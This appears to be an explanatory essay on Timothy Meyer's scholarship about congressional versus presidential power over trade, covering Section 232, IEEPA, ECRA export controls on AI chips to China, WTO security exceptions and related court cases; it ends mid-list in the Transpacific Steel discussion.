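# Timothy Meyer on economic security, presidential power and technology export controls against China

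## Timothy Meyer and the law behind US trade restrictions

Timothy Meyer is an American legal scholar who teaches international business law at Duke University. In his work on US trade, he examines which branch of government may restrict commerce with foreign countries, and how the answer changes when officials describe trade as a matter of national security. Since 2018, presidents of both parties have imposed or kept tariffs on hundreds of billions of dollars of imports and restricted China's access to advanced computer chips, nearly always without a new vote in Congress.

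Meyer served in the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser and clerked for Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, on the federal appeals court for the Tenth Circuit, according to his Duke Law faculty profile, *Timothy Meyer*. He taught at the University of Georgia and at Vanderbilt before joining Duke in 2022. He has testified before the Senate committees on Foreign Relations and on the Judiciary, and he acts as counsel and as an expert in international arbitrations and US court cases. In October 2025 Meyer and other law professors argued to the Supreme Court that the Constitution's original meaning gives the president no independent role in setting tariffs (Brewster, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Meyer was the group's counsel of record, so he has argued one side of a dispute he also studies.

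Meyer mainly studies the division of power between Congress and the president, and chip controls come up in his work as examples of that problem. *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers* (Claussen and Meyer, 2024) lists "extensive new export controls on U.S.-made technologies" among executive actions, alongside security tariffs, trade agreements that Congress never approved, and the attempted bans on TikTok and WeChat. The footnote to that line cites an analysis of the October 2022 chip controls. Duke University's list of his publications from 2009 to 2026, *Timothy Lanier Meyer*, has no title on export controls, so readers mostly have to apply his argument to AI chips themselves.

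### Congress's power, and how much of it Congress gave away

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to lay "Duties", meaning taxes on imports, and to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations". Together these make up the foreign commerce power. No clause gives the president a matching power. He does command the armed forces, negotiate treaties and deal with foreign governments, and much of the dispute is over how far those powers extend to commerce.

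For most of the nineteenth century, Congress set tariff rates itself and, as Claussen and Meyer recount, let the president make only small adjustments in circumstances it had defined. The McKinley Tariff Act of 1890 went further by letting the president suspend duty-free treatment for certain goods if he found that the exporting country's own tariffs were "unequal and unreasonable". The Supreme Court upheld this in *Field v. Clark* (1892), reasoning that Congress may let the president determine a fact on which a law's operation depends. In 1917 the Trading with the Enemy Act gave the president control of cross-border business in wartime, and in 1933 Congress extended that power to any national emergency he declared. In 1934 Congress let the president cut tariffs by agreement with other countries and put the cuts into effect by proclamation.

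Each of these statutes is a delegation, a law that gives some of Congress's power to the president or an agency. At the time, few people doubted that the power belonged to Congress. Franklin Roosevelt told reporters in 1933 that "Congress would never give me complete authority to write tariff schedules."

Under the modern delegations, the president keeps the power to restrict trade but loses the power to liberalise it if Congress does nothing. The authority to negotiate lower tariffs expires unless Congress renews it, while the powers to raise barriers on security grounds have no expiry date.

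### Five statutes

Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 covers imports that threaten national security. The Commerce Department investigates a product, such as steel, and has 270 days to report. If it finds a threat, the president has 90 days to decide whether he agrees and how to respond, usually with a tariff or a quota. The limits are mostly procedural, because the statute ties national security to the economic health of domestic industries, so a great many products can qualify. In 1976 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to section 232 based on the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not hand over its lawmaking power without a principle to guide its use.

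Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows the United States to impose tariffs in response to a foreign government's behaviour. The US Trade Representative, an official in the president's executive office, investigates whether a foreign practice breaks a trade agreement, or is otherwise unfair and burdens US commerce. The Trade Representative must consult the foreign government and hear from the public before imposing tariffs, which lapse after four years unless a beneficiary asks to keep them. The first Trump administration imposed most of its tariffs on Chinese goods under this section.

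The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) requires no agency investigation. The president declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad and endangers national security, foreign policy or the economy. He may then block or regulate almost any transaction in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, including imports and exports. Claussen and Meyer note that this threshold is lower than in the 1962 and 1974 acts, and that IEEPA allows measures beyond tariffs. The president must renew the emergency every year. Congress can end it early, but he may veto the resolution. The Supreme Court set a firmer limit in 2026, when it held that IEEPA does not let the president impose tariffs (Duke Law, 2026).

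The Defense Production Act of 1950 is mainly a tool for directing domestic industry. The president may order companies to put defence contracts ahead of their other customers, allocate scarce materials, and pay to expand production of goods that he finds essential and that US industry would not otherwise supply in time. The act defines "national defence" to include energy, critical infrastructure and emergency preparedness. Most of these powers lapse unless Congress renews them. The act can also restrict trade. In April 2020 the government used the allocation power to keep masks and medical gloves from leaving the country.

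Civilian exports fall under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA), the main statute behind the chip controls. For items subject to US jurisdiction, it covers exports, shipments from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. The government only has to judge that a control serves national security or foreign policy. It need not declare an emergency or find that anyone has injured US industry. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants the licences. Weapons fall under the Arms Export Control Act, one of several other export statutes that Fergusson and Kerr (2021) describe for Congress in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. Before ECRA gave the system a permanent basis in law, the earlier export statute had expired repeatedly, and for most of the years between 1994 and 2018 presidents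 kept civilian controls in force by declaring emergencies under IEEPA.

On paper, ECRA does contain limits. Officials are to weigh a control's effect on the US economy, and to reserve controls that no other country shares for specific security and foreign policy interests. The statute also forbids BIS to charge a fee for processing a licence application. That ban became relevant in August 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, could have licences to sell its H20 chip to China if it paid the government 15 percent of the revenue. Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, calls the payment a tax on exports that Congress never authorised.

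### How a chip export control works

Allen and Goldston (2025), in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, sort AI and semiconductor controls into four kinds: controls on listed items, end users, end uses and services. An exporter must comply with all four.

A company that wants to ship a processor to Shenzhen first looks for it on the Commerce Control List, which gives each entry a code and a technical description. Advanced AI chips have the code 3A090. Goods that match no entry fall into a residual class and can go to most places without a licence. The code and the destination determine whether the item itself needs a licence. Next the company checks the buyer against the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and institutions that BIS regards as a threat, since a sale to one of them can need a licence even when the product is harmless. It must also check how the buyer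 will use the chip, because some uses, such as weapons programmes, require a licence whoever the buyer is. Some services are controlled too, so an American engineer may need permission to help a foreign chip factory even if no US product crosses a border.

If any of these checks shows that a licence is required, the company applies to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. BIS usually announces in advance how it will review applications. An applicant has a real chance of approval under "case-by-case review" but very little under a "presumption of denial".

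All of this would be easy to avoid if it stopped at the US border, since most advanced chips come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea. The foreign direct product rule deals with that problem. It makes a foreign-made product subject to US export law on the strength of how somebody made it, and applying it takes three questions:

1. What is the product? Most versions of the rule cover only certain listed items.
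2. What went into making it? The rule applies if the product comes directly from specified US technology or software, or from a plant in which a major piece of equipment does.
3. Where is it going, and to whom?

The rule dates from 1959 and for sixty years covered little besides military goods and satellites. In 2020 the first Trump administration adopted a version that targeted the Chinese telecoms company Huawei and covered any kind of product. Seagate sold Huawei ordinary hard drives that were on no control list, but the rule still applied because machines in Seagate's overseas factories were themselves the product of controlled US technology. BIS fined Seagate $300 million in 2023.

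### The October 2022 controls

On 7 October 2022, BIS combined these tools against China's AI industry. *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), an article from the American Society of International Law, describes an interim final rule meant to restrict China's ability to obtain advanced computing chips and make its own.

The first part dealt with finished chips. The new entry 3A090 covered any chip that met two thresholds, one for computing speed and one for the rate at which it exchanges data with other chips. For speed, BIS multiplied a chip's operations per second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, and set the threshold at 4,800. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI models, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 4,992. Its data rate of 600 gigabytes a second equalled the other threshold. The A100 therefore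 needed a licence for China, and BIS applied a presumption of denial to applications.

The rule also barred Chinese factories making advanced chips from buying US manufacturing equipment without a licence, and required "U.S. persons" to have one to support such production. A version of the foreign direct product rule blocked supply through third countries. Practically every high-end chip in the world has some link to US technology, as *The United States Announces Export Controls* explains, and China had no substitutes of equal quality, so the rule in effect covered all such chips. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the controls denied China the chips, then the tools to make them, then the components to build the tools.

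Nvidia legally got around the export controls by cutting the A100's data rate to 400 gigabytes a second, leaving its computing speed unchanged, and selling the result in China as the A800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the data-rate test and tightened the rest of the rule. Much chip control since then has followed the same pattern, in which officials set a threshold, a company sells a product just below it, and officials write a new rule. This is one reason officials want to be able to write rules quickly.

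In late 2026, exporting advanced AI chips to China still requires a licence. BIS has judged applications for Nvidia's more powerful H200 case by case since January, but Beijing has restricted imports of the chip, and in November Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping it there, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre, anywhere, that provides large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H200s. The rule also repeals most of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model.

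### How far export controls escape the Administrative Procedure Act

The Administrative Procedure Act (APA) is the ordinary check on US agencies. An agency that wants to make a rule must publish a proposal and consider the public's comments, and anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary or as beyond the agency's powers. The president is not an "agency" under the act, so his orders under Section 232 or IEEPA fall outside it. The act exempts agencies from the comment process when they perform foreign affairs functions, but this exception does not by itself exempt them from judicial review.

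ECRA's exemption is much wider. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under ECRA from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The only exceptions are penalties for violating export controls and penalties under the rules against joining foreign boycotts. Before BIS amends its regulations, the president must notify one committee in each house of Congress and explain the reasons for the change, but the committees have no vote.

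The previous export statute had a similar exemption, but its *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section in the U.S. Code also said that Congress intended the public to have a meaningful chance to comment, "to the extent practicable", before controls took effect. Section 4821 does not include that statement. ECRA requires a comment period when the government identifies "emerging and foundational technologies" for control, but BIS can usually act under its more general powers instead.

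BIS uses this freedom routinely. In September 2025 it issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended the rule that November as part of a deal with China over rare earths, and a year later extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) cites the ECRA exemption and adds that the bureau did not consider the comments it had received on the Affiliates Rule. The data-centre rule of November 2026 took effect the day it was published, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff, not to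 Commerce.

A company can still challenge a control in court by claiming that it violates the Constitution or that BIS acted *ultra vires*, outside any power that Congress gave it. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, made the second claim after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, but in 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. Under the court's test, a company must show that BIS violated a specific prohibition in the statute that is clear and mandatory. Showing that BIS probably misread ECRA is not enough, and the act contains few prohibitions that meet the test.

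## 2018 to 2022: Congress, the president and the exceptions in trade law

Changji Esquel's challenge failed largely because Congress put few firm prohibitions into ECRA. Congress has written many modern trade laws just as loosely, and during the first Trump administration Meyer set out to explain why. Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, then his colleague at Vanderbilt's law school, argue in *Trade and the Separation of Powers* (2019) that the American dispute over trade is about who holds constitutional power as well as who gains and loses money.

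### Two views of trade

Americans have understood trade law in two ways, which the authors call paradigms. Under the domestic economics paradigm, a tariff is economic policy, like a tax or a subsidy. It raises revenue, protects new industries and supports wages, so it belongs to Congress, where farmers from one state can bargain with manufacturers from another. Under the foreign affairs paradigm, trade is a branch of diplomacy. The government uses it to reward friends, punish enemies and try to set the rules for other countries, so the president should be in charge.

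This split differs from the one between protection and free trade, because Congress can cut a tariff to expose a domestic monopoly to foreign competition, and a president can raise one to punish a foreign government.

Congress mostly followed the domestic view until the early twentieth century. Its 1890 tariff listed chemicals individually, including blue vitriol, bone-char and borax. In 1880 customs and excise taxes supplied 90 percent of federal revenue. By 1930 their share had dropped to 25 percent and the income tax supplied 59 percent, so the government no longer depended on tariffs for revenue.

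In 1930 Congress passed the Smoot-Hawley Tariff, its last large-scale attempt to set rates itself. The average tariff rose by about 20 percent, foreign governments retaliated, and within two years American imports and exports had each fallen by roughly 40 percent. The Depression caused much of that decline, but people blamed the tariff. Congress responded in 1934 with the Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act, a three-page law that let the president cut rates by up to half through agreements with other countries.

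In the same years the Supreme Court developed what scholars call foreign affairs exceptionalism, the habit of deferring more to the president when a case touches foreign relations. In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936) it called the president the "sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations". The Second World War left the United States as the only major industrial country with its factories intact. Even unions supported lower tariffs, and presidents promoted trade agreements as a defence against communism. Harry Truman relied on the 1934 act to join the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), now the core of the WTO's rules on goods. Throughout the 1950s Congress repeatedly declared that it neither approved nor disapproved of GATT.

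By the 1960s tariffs had fallen far enough for negotiators to turn to other barriers, such as antidumping duties and the way customs officials valued imports. Congress had not authorized the president to negotiate over these. Lyndon Johnson did so anyway, and Congress refused to implement part of what he had agreed to. The Trade Act of 1974 introduced a compromise called fast-track approval, under which the president negotiates agreements and Congress votes on them on an expedited schedule, without amendments.

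After the Cold War, presidents kept signing trade agreements, but the authors think these were no longer connected to either of the older purposes. Barack Obama presented the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a twelve-country agreement, as a way to counter China. Most of its text came from earlier US agreements, and the government forecast that it would add 0.15 percent to GDP after fifteen years. By the 2016 election, Donald Trump, Bernie Sanders and Hillary Clinton all opposed it.

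*Trade and the Separation of Powers* links this collapse in support to the way presidents made the agreements. Of the 566 people on the committees that advised the government on the Pacific agreement, 480 were industry lobbyists or executives. Economists who favour free trade usually recommend lowering barriers first and helping the losers through separate legislation, but once an agreement has passed, its supporters have what they wanted and have little reason to bargain. With an ordinary bill, a senator from Ohio could have refused to support it until it included help for laid-off workers.

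This is plausible, but the evidence is mostly the order of events. In 2016 Britain voted to leave the European Union, and nationalist parties were gaining ground across Europe, under constitutions that divide power over trade quite differently from the American one. Chinese competition is a rival explanation, since studies the authors cite found that China's entry into the WTO in 2001 eliminated more American manufacturing jobs than the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) did. The authors also treat China's entry as a constitutional failure, because Congress had no formal vote on it. However, Congress voted in 2000 to give China permanent normal tariff treatment, knowing that China was about to join.

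### The case for presidential control

The usual argument for leaving trade to the president starts with Smoot-Hawley. When Congress sets tariffs, members support protection for each other's industries in return for protection for their own, and tariffs end up higher than almost anyone wanted. A president answers to voters across the whole country. He can also make offers to foreign governments and keep them, and he can act with more expertise, speed and secrecy than Congress can.

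Meyer and Sitaraman consider most of these advantages slight. Congress writes the laws on drug safety and bank regulation even though the executive branch knows more about those subjects, as it does about trade. Speed hardly matters in negotiations that take years, such as the talks that created the WTO, which lasted from 1986 to 1994. Classifying a draft agreement mainly keeps it from Americans, because the foreign government already has it.

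They also doubt that presidents serve the whole country. A president needs a winning coalition, and lobbyists can capture a White House as easily as a congressional committee. A small business that gets nowhere with one member of Congress can try hundreds of others, but there is only one president. The authors think the framers wanted local interests to have this kind of access.

Their reply is weakest on bargaining. They acknowledge that Congress's rebuff to Johnson hurt American credibility in later talks, and a foreign government has little reason to make its best offer if Congress can rewrite the deal afterwards. They accept that fast-track makes more agreements possible, but argue that those agreements have shallow support and are vulnerable when the political mood changes.

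The reply also fits tariffs and trade agreements, on which the argument is built, better than it fits export controls. The authors would judge the need for speed by whether there is an emergency, and they think trade conflicts rarely pose an immediate risk to security. Chip controls are a harder case. Nvidia had a redesigned processor ready for China within months of the October 2022 rule, and a long public debate before a control takes effect gives buyers time to stockpile.

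### Fast-track, trade wars and withdrawal

*Trade and the Separation of Powers* argues that Congress lost power through fast-track, which many legal scholars had described as Congress taking power back. Before 1974, an agreement on non-tariff barriers had to pass as an ordinary bill, open to debate and amendment, and fast-track took that away. The paper's reasoning supports a return to the ordinary process, even though that would mean fewer agreements.

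They worry that the president can start a trade war alone. In August 2018 Trump announced that he would double the steel tariff on Turkey, partly to get an American pastor out of detention. The move led to the *Transpacific Steel* case. To stop a tariff like that, Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to overcome a veto. They discuss a bill from the Republican senator Bob Corker that would have reversed this by making a Section 232 tariff only a proposal until Congress approved it in a guaranteed vote. The bill used the fast-track procedure to give Congress more say, while still allowing quick action in a real emergency.

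The authors believe Congress could forbid a president to withdraw from a trade agreement, because these agreements rest on Congress's power over foreign commerce. Since NAFTA, Congress has instead generally written the laws that put trade agreements into effect so that they lapse when the United States stops being a party, which the authors read as implied permission for the president to withdraw. But in *Clinton v. City of New York* (1998) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the president cancel parts of statutes, and a withdrawal that ends a whole statute looks similar. A president might therefore withdraw from an agreement and still have to apply it at home.

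A president who can credibly threaten to quit a trade agreement has leverage over Congress. He can renegotiate the agreement on terms Congress likes less than the old ones, and Congress will probably accept them because the alternative is no agreement.

### The steel importers' lawsuit

Meyer also challenged these powers in court. In March 2018 Trump used Section 232 to put a 25 percent tariff on imported steel. That June the American Institute for International Steel, an association of companies that import and use foreign steel, sued together with two firms, and Meyer was one of their lawyers. They argued only that Congress had no right to give a president that much power, not that Trump had misused Section 232.

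The steel tariff showed how broadly the government could interpret Section 232. Defense Secretary James Mattis had written that the military needed only about 3 percent of US steel production. But the Commerce Department found that no mill could survive on defence orders alone, and that mills needed to run at 80 percent of capacity to stay profitable. They had run at 69.4 percent in 2016.

The Supreme Court's test for such nondelegation claims, set in 1928, is whether Congress gave the president an "intelligible principle" to follow. The American Institute for International Steel's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2020), its request for a Supreme Court hearing, argues that Section 232 contains no such principle. The president may choose a tariff, a quota or a fee, of any size and for any length of time, and may exempt some countries. He may count almost any harm to a domestic industry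 as a security threat, and the law gives him no standard for weighing the cost to companies that buy steel.

The obstacle for the importers was *Federal Energy Administration v. Algonquin SNG*, a 1976 Supreme Court ruling on Section 232 and licence fees on imported oil. The Court had called the statute's standards "clearly sufficient to meet any delegation doctrine attack". The importers answered that the companies and states in *Algonquin* had asked for a narrow reading of the statute, whereas the importers were asking the Court to strike it down.

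In March 2019 three judges of the Court of International Trade ruled for the government because they considered themselves bound by *Algonquin*. But two wrote that Section 232 seemed to invite the president to regulate commerce by means reserved for Congress, and the third, Gary Katzmann, found it "difficult to escape the conclusion" that the statute violated the separation of powers. The federal appeals court upheld the ruling in February 2020. Judge Taranto (2020), in *American Institute for International Steel, Inc. v. United States*, expressly declined to say how the case would have come out without *Algonquin*. Later that year the Supreme Court refused to hear the case.

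The government also argued that the president's own powers over foreign affairs and national security supported the tariffs. Meyer and Sitaraman had already rejected that kind of claim, arguing that the president has no constitutional authority of his own over the domestic economy, so he can regulate it only as far as Congress allows. The appeals court did not need to settle the point, because *Algonquin* was enough to decide the case.

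### Why trade law has exceptions

Trade restrictions also have to comply with international law. GATT caps each member's tariffs, forbids discrimination between trading partners or against imported goods, and bans most export restrictions other than taxes. A government that wants to break these rules needs an exception. In *The Political Economy of WTO Exceptions*, Meyer (2022) asks how those exceptions change domestic politics.

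Lawyers usually explain exceptions in trade law in one of two ways. Some say they leave room for goals outside trade, such as public health. Others say they act as a safety valve, letting a government give in to overwhelming pressure from an industry without destroying the agreement. Meyer thinks both accounts miss how governments actually make policy, and he offers a third, which he calls channelling.

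Suppose American shrimpers want protection from cheap imports. If the government raises the tariff above its WTO limit, other countries may retaliate against American oranges, and the orange growers will lobby against the tariff. If the government instead bans shrimp caught in ways that kill sea turtles, it can claim an environmental exception. If the claim succeeds, other countries cannot lawfully retaliate, so the orange growers have no reason to object. The shrimpers get less protection than they hoped, and the environmentalists gain an ally with a financial stake in the ban. Meyer thinks this trade-off is good for the public, because causes like conservation benefit everyone a little and so attract few determined lobbyists.

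WTO judges have often rejected such bargains. In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes to reduce youth smoking, but exempted menthol, apparently because the Congressional Black Caucus insisted. Indonesia, which makes clove cigarettes, complained of discrimination and won. By Indonesia's own figures, about 1.1 million young Americans regularly smoked menthol cigarettes and only 6,800 smoked clove cigarettes. Meyer concedes that those numbers undermine the health argument for exempting menthol, but they also make it hard to believe that Congress intended to harm the clove trade.

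Meyer would replace the search for pure motives with a "Predominant Motive" test. A measure would qualify for an exception if its main purpose was a permitted one, even if it also protected a domestic industry. Judges would still infer the purpose from the measure's design and likely effects, but they would no longer ask whether a less restrictive measure could have achieved the same purpose. Dropping that question would give a government whose main purpose is permitted much less reason to limit the protection.

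Meyer applies the argument most to climate policy. Governments often subsidise renewable energy on condition that the equipment is made locally, which breaks the rule against favouring domestic goods. India lost a WTO case over such a condition for solar panels. Meyer defends these conditions by arguing that local factories and their workers give a climate programme political support it would otherwise lack. If the condition leads to more spending on clean energy, the benefit may outweigh the higher cost of the equipment.

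The argument depends on that condition. Protection can also slow the transition to clean energy by making equipment more expensive. When Trump put tariffs on imported solar panels, the US solar industry's trade association said they would eliminate 31 installation jobs for every panel manufacturing job they created. Meyer gives a reason to expect the political gain, but he does not weigh it against the harm from higher prices.

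Simon Lester, a trade lawyer, disagreed with an earlier version of the argument on the International Economic Law and Policy Blog. Meyer (2021) replied in *Tim Meyer Responds on Exceptions and "Mixed Motives"* that both wanted more flexible rules but that Lester saw less need to loosen GATT's general exceptions. Meyer returned to local content rules in another reply on the blog in October 2023. He does not appear to have applied his reasoning to the CHIPS Act, the August 2022 law that subsidises semiconductor factories in the United States.

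### Who decides what counts as security

GATT's security exception, Article XXI, lets a member take any action "it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The action must also relate to nuclear materials, arms or supplies for the military, or be taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations. The United States has long maintained that the words "it considers" leave the whole judgement to the country invoking the exception. Governments invoked it several dozen times after 1947, but no panel interpreted it until 2019.

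The first case concerned Russia's limits on Ukrainian goods crossing its territory. The panel ruled that it could decide for itself whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. A country may define its own security interests, but it has to state them, and its measure must be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won on that basis. In a second case, Saudi Arabia won only in part. The panel accepted that it could cut off dealings with Qatar to guard against terrorism, but saw no connection between that aim and the country's failure to prosecute a Saudi company that was pirating a Qatari broadcaster's programmes.

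Meyer concludes that the US steel tariffs "almost certainly" had nothing to do with an emergency in international relations. He describes them as a case of channelling. Trump reportedly told his staff in 2017 to bring him some tariffs, many of his advisers objected, and officials overcame the objections by finding a legal basis in national security. WTO panels later reached the same conclusion as Meyer about the lack of an emergency, and ruled against the steel and aluminium tariffs on that ground in December 2022.

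Meyer wants to relax the WTO's ordinary exceptions rather than simply make the WTO stricter. In his account, narrow readings of those exceptions pushed governments towards security claims, which are much harder to police. He designed the Predominant Motive test for the ordinary exceptions and did not extend it to Article XXI. There is good reason to be cautious about extending it, because his defence of mixed motives rests on respect for political bargaining, and a president who acts alone under Section 232 has to bargain with far fewer people than Congress does.

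China filed a WTO complaint against the October 2022 chip controls three days after the first of the steel rulings. The complaint is the most direct test so far of whether the security exception in GATT Article XXI covers export controls on advanced technology. A licence requirement aimed at China is hard to reconcile with GATT's rules on export restrictions and equal treatment, so the outcome would probably depend on that exception. The United States has a better argument than it had on steel, because it can avoid having to prove an emergency by saying that the chips would supply China's military. A panel would then have to decide whether that argument covers chips sold to ordinary Chinese companies.

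No panel has ruled on the complaint, and a ruling might change little. The United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body since the first Trump administration, leaving it without enough judges to hear cases. A country that loses before a panel can still appeal, which stops the ruling from taking legal effect. The United States did this with the steel rulings in January 2023.

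## 2023 to 2025: economic warfare, economic security and presidential regulation

With WTO rulings stalled, opponents of US trade restrictions had a better chance in American courts. In June 2022 the Supreme Court gave those courts a strong basis for limiting executive action when it rejected a federal climate rule in *West Virginia v. EPA*. The ruling confirmed the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic and political significance.

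Meyer had long argued that presidents hold too much power over trade, but in *The National Security Consequences of the Major Questions Doctrine*, Meyer and Sitaraman (2023) warn that the doctrine could deprive the United States of tools it needs against hostile governments.

### Economic warfare and the major questions doctrine

Under *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of a statute unless Congress had settled the precise question. Under the major questions doctrine, by contrast, once a judge decides that a question is major, the agency loses unless Congress has clearly given it the power it claims. Judges decide whether a question is major by looking at how large the policy's effects are and whether the government has claimed such a power before.

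The authors think this is dangerous because countries now fight with economic measures. Nuclear powers avoid direct war with each other, and a globalised economy offers other ways to hurt an enemy. George W. Bush's Treasury cut terrorist groups off from banks, Obama used sanctions to push Iran into a nuclear agreement, Trump put tariffs on China, and Biden banned Russian oil.

All of these measures relied at least partly on broad statutes, and some had larger effects than policies the Supreme Court had already stopped, such as a pandemic ban on evictions. The United States had bought about $13 billion of Russian oil and gasoline in the year before Biden banned them, and the ban helped push gasoline prices to record highs. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that Trump's tariffs cost the average household $1,277 in 2020. Using Section 232 to impose tariffs was also new, since no president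 had done so in the 56 years before 2018.

Meyer and Sitaraman expect that if courts applied the doctrine consistently, opponents of a sanction would sue in the friendliest court they could find and ask for an immediate injunction. A foreign government could then wait for the ruling instead of negotiating. They also suggest that a president without economic tools might turn to drone or air strikes. This point is speculative. Their examples include Bill Clinton's missile strikes of 1998 and Trump's killing of the Iranian general Qassem Suleimani, but both presidents used force even though they had sanctions available.

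The authors argue that exempting foreign affairs from the doctrine would not avoid these problems, for two main reasons. First, judges would have to sort policies into foreign and domestic, and many are both. For example, using the Defense Production Act to build up chip manufacturing at home is industrial policy, but it also reduces dependence on foreign suppliers. Second, an exemption would encourage presidents to use foreign affairs statutes for domestic purposes, as Jimmy Carter did in 1980. He wanted Americans to use less oil, both imported and domestic, so he used Section 232 to charge a fee on imports and designed the scheme so that domestic oil bore part of the cost.

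Meyer and Sitaraman would prefer Congress to write more precise statutes, but they doubt that it will. If it doesn't, they want judges to accept more general permission from Congress. Congress never specifically approved a system of advance limits on Chinese investment, for example, but it clearly let the president restrict investments that threaten national security. They expect judges to be selective instead, and to treat measures against China, which both parties distrust, more favorably than climate policy.

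The article discusses China in connection with tariffs, investment limits, critical minerals and the attempted bans on TikTok and WeChat. The authors do not discuss ECRA or export controls, although the October 2022 chip rule was already in force. Their closest example is a 2019 order by Trump that let the Commerce Department exclude foreign technology suppliers from the American market. They call that system "considerably more novel" than the climate rule the Supreme Court rejected. The chip rule was also new and costly, but Congress had written ECRA specifically to control technology exports.

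### Whether courts defer anyway

Ezra (2025) considers this alarm misguided. In *Foreign Affairs Exceptionalism in Statutory Interpretation*, he argues that the Supreme Court already applies a "Reverse Major Questions Doctrine" in foreign affairs, choosing the broader of two plausible readings when a president relies on a statute that touches national security. His examples include *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Court let the president suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of a deal to free hostages, and *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which it upheld a ban on travellers from several countries. He thinks the Court does this to avoid deciding how much the president could do under the Constitution alone.

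Most of Ezra's main cases concern passports, detention and immigration, so they are weak evidence about tariffs or technology. Even if he is right, he answers only half of the 2023 argument. Courts would be less likely to take economic weapons away from presidents, but presidents would have more reason to present domestic policy as foreign policy. Meyer and Sitaraman had predicted that the Court would probably try to exempt foreign affairs.

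An unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), finds that before the 2010s presidents mostly used Section 232 and IEEPA in particular foreign crises, for example to stop imports of Iranian oil or to freeze terrorists' assets. More recently they have used the same statutes to rebuild American industry. Presidents have also blocked nine foreign takeovers on security grounds, seven of them after 2015.

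The note concludes that courts should stop deferring on such measures and apply the major questions doctrine, because a plan to revive manufacturing does not need the speed and secrecy that used to justify deference. According to the note, judges would not have to label each measure foreign or domestic, though it concedes that the distinction may affect how they read a statute. Judges would therefore still face the problem of classifying measures. The note's case for strict review is weaker for chip controls, which look more like the older kind of measure because they aim to limit what a foreign country can do.

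### Constitutional claims in trade cases

On trade, Ezra relies on Claussen and Meyer, whose 2024 article *Economic Security and the Separation of Powers* examines what government lawyers have told the courts. They found that the Trump and Biden administrations both treated trade as part of national security, and that both used this to argue that the president's own constitutional powers broaden the reach of the trade statutes.

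Courts once rejected that kind of reasoning. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a merchant ship, even though he had obeyed orders, because those orders went further than Congress's statute allowed.

The government invoked the president's foreign affairs powers against the steel importers. In cases over TikTok and the Section 301 tariffs on China, it also argued that the APA's ordinary rules did not apply to its decisions. The Court of International Trade rejected that argument for the China tariffs in 2022, when Biden was president. In 2023 Congress approved a trade agreement with Taiwan and required the Trade Representative to show Congress drafts of any later one. Biden signed the law but said he would ignore such requirements where they infringed on his power to negotiate.

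Biden's claim about Taiwan was more modest than the claims about tariffs. The Constitution gives Congress the power to set tariffs, but it gives the president a role in negotiation, and Claussen and Meyer accept that he may control negotiations. But they think even unsuccessful claims matter, because many foreign affairs decisions never reach a court and officials can act on their own view of the president's powers. Judges can also reach the result the government wants without openly accepting its constitutional argument.

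### *Transpacific Steel*

The paper's clearest example is *Transpacific Steel v. United States*, the case over Trump's doubled tariff on Turkish steel. Section 232 gives the president 90 days to decide on a response and another 15 to carry it out. Trump met both deadlines when he imposed the original steel tariff in March 2018, but he raised the rate for Turkey that August, months after the deadlines had passed.

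Importers sued, and three judges of the Court of International Trade unanimously ruled the increase unlawful. They relied heavily on the history of the deadlines, which Congress had added in 1988 because presidents kept changing old measures, sometimes years later, without having to justify them again.

On appeal, the government argued that the president's power to keep acting was strongest in matters that were "quintessentially executive in nature", such as foreign policy and national security. In 2021 the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for these cases, ruled for the government by two votes to one, in three steps:

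1. The majority divided the 15-day rule into two commands, one to act and one to act on time. A president who missed the deadline had broken the second command but could still carry out the first.
2. It read "action" to include a plan that the president carries out over time, so a later tariff could form part of a plan he had adopted before the deadline.
3. It assumed that Congress had meant to preserve the president's earlier freedom to modify his measures, although the Court of International Trade thought Congress had added the deadlines to end it.

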